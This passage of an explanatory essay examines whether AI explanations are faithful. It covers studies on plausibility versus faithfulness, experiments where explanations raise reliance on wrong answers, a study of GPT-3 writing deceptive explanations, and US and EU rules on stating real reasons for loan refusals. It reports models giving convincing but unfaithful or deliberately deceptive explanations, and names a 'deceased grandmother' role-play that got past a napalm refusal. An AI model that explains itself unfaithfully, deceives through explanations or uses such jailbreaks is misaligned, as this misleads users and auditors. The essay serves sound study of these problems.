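If readers find 90% of the unfaithful explanations convincing, the probability that a convincing explanation is faithful falls to 0.51. A reader then learns almost nothing from being convinced, because the probability was already 0.5 before they read the explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that training pushes language models towards explanations that are convincing but unfaithful, because it rewards text that seems coherent to people. Most evaluations of explanations likewise measure plausibility. A rater who sees only the text can't tell whether a convincing explanation is faithful, so training can make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

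Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful. This could happen when the true reason sounds bad. If a model predicted epilepsy from the day of the appointment, raters would prefer an explanation about blood tests, and training would reward the model for giving it. When the true reason is sensible, an explanation can be both plausible and faithful. The argument is based on how training works, not on an experiment, and it gives a stronger reason to distrust plausibility than to believe that training makes explanations less faithful.

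In one experiment, however, Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Gemma 2 with activation patching, and the versions with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. GPT-4o rated plausibility by scoring each explanation −1, 0 or 1 on six criteria, including clarity and sufficient detail.

Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample was only six models. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In addition, one criterion was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not observe.

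Another problem is that the correlation is across models, while a reader usually has to judge explanations from a single model. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better on both measures. This may be a reason to choose a better model, but it doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is more faithful.

Individual explanations can also go against the trend. When asked what kind of parents make the happiest child, both 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 chose "loving couple". The version trained to follow instructions explained that such a couple provides a supportive and nurturing environment, and this explanation scored 0.56 for faithfulness. The version without that training gave a much worse argument, that the other options "are related to the parents, but loving couple best describes parents", yet its explanation scored 0.70.

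In Hase and colleagues' study, people's ratings of explanations hardly correlated with how much the explanations helped an observer predict the model's answers. So finding an explanation convincing is at best weak evidence that it is faithful.

### Explanations make people agree more

People often treat a convincing explanation as a reason to accept the answer that comes with it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies in which explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system even when it was wrong. The paper suggests this may happen because people do not think hard about an explanation, judge it by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise, or trust a system simply because it gives explanations.

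Kim and colleagues wanted to find out what people look for in a language model's answers, so they first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained an answer, the more they could rely on it. Participants also looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. Kim and colleagues had prepared Theta's responses in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, so that they could control three things: whether the answer was correct, whether an explanation came with it, and whether it included links to sources. Each participant saw responses of every kind. Explanations and sources had different effects:

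| Added to the answer | Reliance on correct answers | Reliance on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | rose | rose |
| Sources | rose, but less than with an explanation | fell |

Explanations and sources both made participants more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. An explanation of a wrong answer could therefore discourage people from asking a question that would have exposed the mistake.

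If a system is usually right, people can become more accurate by agreeing with it more often, even if they get worse at spotting its mistakes. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions, people accept 70% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 80% and 55%. If the system is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 69% to 76.5%. If it is right only half the time, their accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5%. In both cases, the share of wrong answers they reject falls from 60% to 45%, but a study that measured only overall accuracy in the first case would miss this.

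Contradictions in an explanation can make people rely less on a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. Participants relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with no explanation. The contradictions arose naturally when the researchers generated the responses, so these three explanations may have differed from the other nine in other ways too. But a smaller study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, also found that contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers.

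This helps only when a reader can see the contradiction. A user who asked Gemini 2.5 Flash only one of the two questions about the river and the salt flat would have had no warning. Training a model to be more consistent could make its wrong answers harder to spot if it removed the contradictions but not the errors.

Length is also a poor guide to how far to trust an explanation. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations, and suggest that models give explanations by default because human raters prefer wordy responses. But in Anthropic's tests with planted hints, the reasoning texts that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

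### Explanations written to deceive

Explanations can be even more persuasive when a model writes them to support a false claim. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,192 people. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some participants received only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also received a reason.

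The researchers produced the explanations by having GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because…", whether or not the statement was false. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than the same wrong verdicts without explanations. They increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, reading level or tone, so these features probably don't account for the difference.

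Whether an explanation supported its verdict mattered more than how well people did on a test of reflective thinking, and high scorers were not necessarily better protected against deceptive explanations. People found explanations less credible when the verdict didn't follow from them. One false headline, for example, claimed that the health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an event with a particular name on 2 April. The deceptive explanation described a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't show that the organisation had announced the event, and a reader can notice this without looking anything up. But this check can't expose a valid argument built on false claims.

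At least one of the study's examples is mislabeled. The paper lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. If the experiment used the same labels, some of the persuasion it attributes to deception came from people accepting a correct explanation. The findings on news headlines don't depend on this item, but they are specific to GPT-3, and newer models might write better explanations, deceptive or not.

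### When explanations help

Explanations sometimes help people make better judgments. Danry and colleagues cite other studies in which honest explanations helped people judge whether information was true, or made them less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes. In the study of lung X-rays that Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring cite, radiologists became more accurate when the system highlighted regions of the image. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

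The radiologists and the participants with sources could check the explanation against something else. A radiologist could see whether the highlighted region contained a lesion, and a participant could open a link and read the page. Readers can also look for contradictions by comparing one statement with another, but this is a weaker check.

People also have to check the sources. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links an AI search engine gave them. Other researchers have found that such search engines often cite inaccurate sources or make claims that their sources don't support. A link that nobody opens may make an answer look more reliable without helping people judge how far to trust it.

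### Checking an answer and auditing a process

Kim and colleagues point out that their explanations describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to check the answer.

One of the questions asked how many grains of rice Sue puts on the last square of a Go board if she puts one grain on the first square and doubles the number on each square after that. Suppose a model answers 2³⁶⁰ and explains that a Go board has 361 places. A reader can check the doubling and the number of places separately, and may notice that 361 is the number of points where the lines cross, which is where players put their stones. The board has only 18 × 18 = 324 squares, so the answer should be 2³²³. The explanation helps the reader find the mistake, and it would help just as much if the model had copied 2³⁶⁰ from a web page and made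 up the steps afterwards.

Auditing a decision process means finding out what leads a system to its decisions, usually to predict what it will do in other cases or to judge whether its reasons are acceptable. An unfaithful explanation doesn't help with this, even if every claim in it is true. Checking those claims can give an auditor false confidence, because each true claim makes the explanation seem more trustworthy.

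Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make napalm. The explanation for the refusal listed "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. Someone checking this answer can easily confirm that the refusal was right. An auditor, however, wants to know whether the model will refuse similar requests, and the explanation suggests that it will whenever those words appear. But the model complied when a user asked it to play a deceased grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory.

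Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the model hadn't based its refusal on the chemical. The example doesn't fully support this, because the word may have contributed to the first refusal and the story may have outweighed it in the second case. Either way, the explanation was a poor basis for an audit, because an auditor who relied on it would have approved a model whose refusal a short story could bypass.

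Loan decisions are hard to check. Nobody can know in advance whether an applicant will repay, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will ever find out. A clerk can check only whether the refusal follows the bank's policy. A refusal that follows the policy can still be unlawful if the bank made it for a forbidden reason, so knowing the real reason matters even when the decision looks right.

### Reasons that US lenders owe

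In the United States, the right to specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it. The CFPB commentary requires lenders to give the factors they actually used and forbids them to leave out any principal reason for the refusal.

Under Regulation B, a reason close to the real one is not enough. The regulation's sample forms list common reasons, but the notes to these forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, warn lenders not to tick the nearest reason if they used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A system that chooses from a fixed list of reason codes therefore can't give a lawful reason when the real factor isn't on the list, however well its choices match an expert's.

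The commentary describes two ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. The other uses the average among all applicants. Here is an invented example of the first method, with a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
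|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| Existing debt | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Postcode | 8 | 26 | 18 |
| Time in job | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 75 | 103 | 28 |

The applicant did lose points for debt. But postcode accounts for 18 of the 28 missing points, so a letter that mentioned only debt would leave out the main reason.

A neural network doesn't usually assign points to each factor for a lender to read off. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results. A bank could replace each of the applicant's details with a typical value and measure how much the network's score changes. The result may depend on which values the bank treats as typical, just as the two methods in the commentary can rank factors differently. So even an accurate list of reasons depends partly on who the bank compares the applicant with.

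In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on adverse action notices, one about complex algorithms and one about the sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new circular in May 2026 again told lenders that complex algorithms don't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, and his column is weaker evidence than an official text would be. The duty to give such reasons comes from the law and the regulation, not from the circulars.

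Regulation B itself also changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice for harming one group more than others, even if the lender hadn't intended this. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the changes in court in October.

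If the change stands, accurate reasons may matter more, because a complaint under Regulation B would be more likely to depend on why the lender refused someone. Under the effects test, a complaint could start from unequal refusal rates. The CFPB explained in one of the withdrawn circulars that the notices help to prevent and identify discrimination, and help applicants to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes. A notice can't do these things if it gives a reason the lender didn't use.

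### The European judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) describes the Austrian case, in which the explanation didn't match the decision. The credit-scoring company gave the customer a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that she had very good credit, but the mobile operator had used an assessment that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

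The case arose under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. The court interpreted this as a right to know the procedure and principles "actually applied", so if the two results did differ, the company had to explain how it had reached the one that led to the refusal.

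The judges based this on the purpose of the right, which is to let people comment on an automated decision and contest it. Someone can't contest a decision effectively if they have been given the wrong reasons for it. The court also held that a complex decision process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

However, the judgment doesn't require a full account of the computation. Neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be acceptable, because neither is clear and concise enough. The court suggested instead telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is much the same as what a counterfactual test measures. A bank could do this without knowing how each layer of its network works.

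Customers may still struggle to check whether such an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to the customer, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could verify the explanation. The CJEU didn't make these disclosures a general requirement. When a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The regulator or court may then be able to check the explanation even if the customer can't.

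### A loan refusal

Suppose the invented bank's postcode network rejects a northerner and gives "too much existing debt" as the reason. She does have a lot of debt, and the reason agrees with the bank's policy and would convince most people who read her file. But the network still rejects her when the bank lowers the debt on her application, and approves the loan when the bank changes only her postcode.

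A letter that gives debt as the reason would meet neither standard. Under the US rules, it would name a factor the network didn't use and omit the one it did. Under the European judgment, it would describe a principle the bank hadn't applied. Neither the CFPB commentary nor the CJEU judgment makes an exception for a reason that would have justified the same refusal.

The bank might reply that any of its loan officers would have refused her because of the debt. Under the US commentary, when a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the network rejected her, the reason has to come from the network, even if an officer approved the wording and signed the letter. If she passed the network's assessment and an officer then refused the loan because of her debt, debt would be the correct reason.

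A different network might reject anyone who has high debt or lives in the north. If an applicant meets both conditions, changing only her debt or only her postcode would not change the decision, so a bank that tested one factor at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The decision would reverse only if the bank changed both together. Since either factor alone is enough for a refusal, the safest course would be to list both in the refusal letter.

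In every version of the case, the bank should choose the reasons by measuring what affects the decision. A language model can then put them into clear sentences, as long as someone checks that it hasn't added or removed any. For the first network, an accurate letter would tell the applicant that the bank refused her because of her postcode and would have approved the same application from the south of the town. The bank may not want to send that letter, and the applicant may have grounds for a complaint if it does. To avoid having to send it, the bank needs to stop the network from using the postcode, because changing the explanation would not change the decision.
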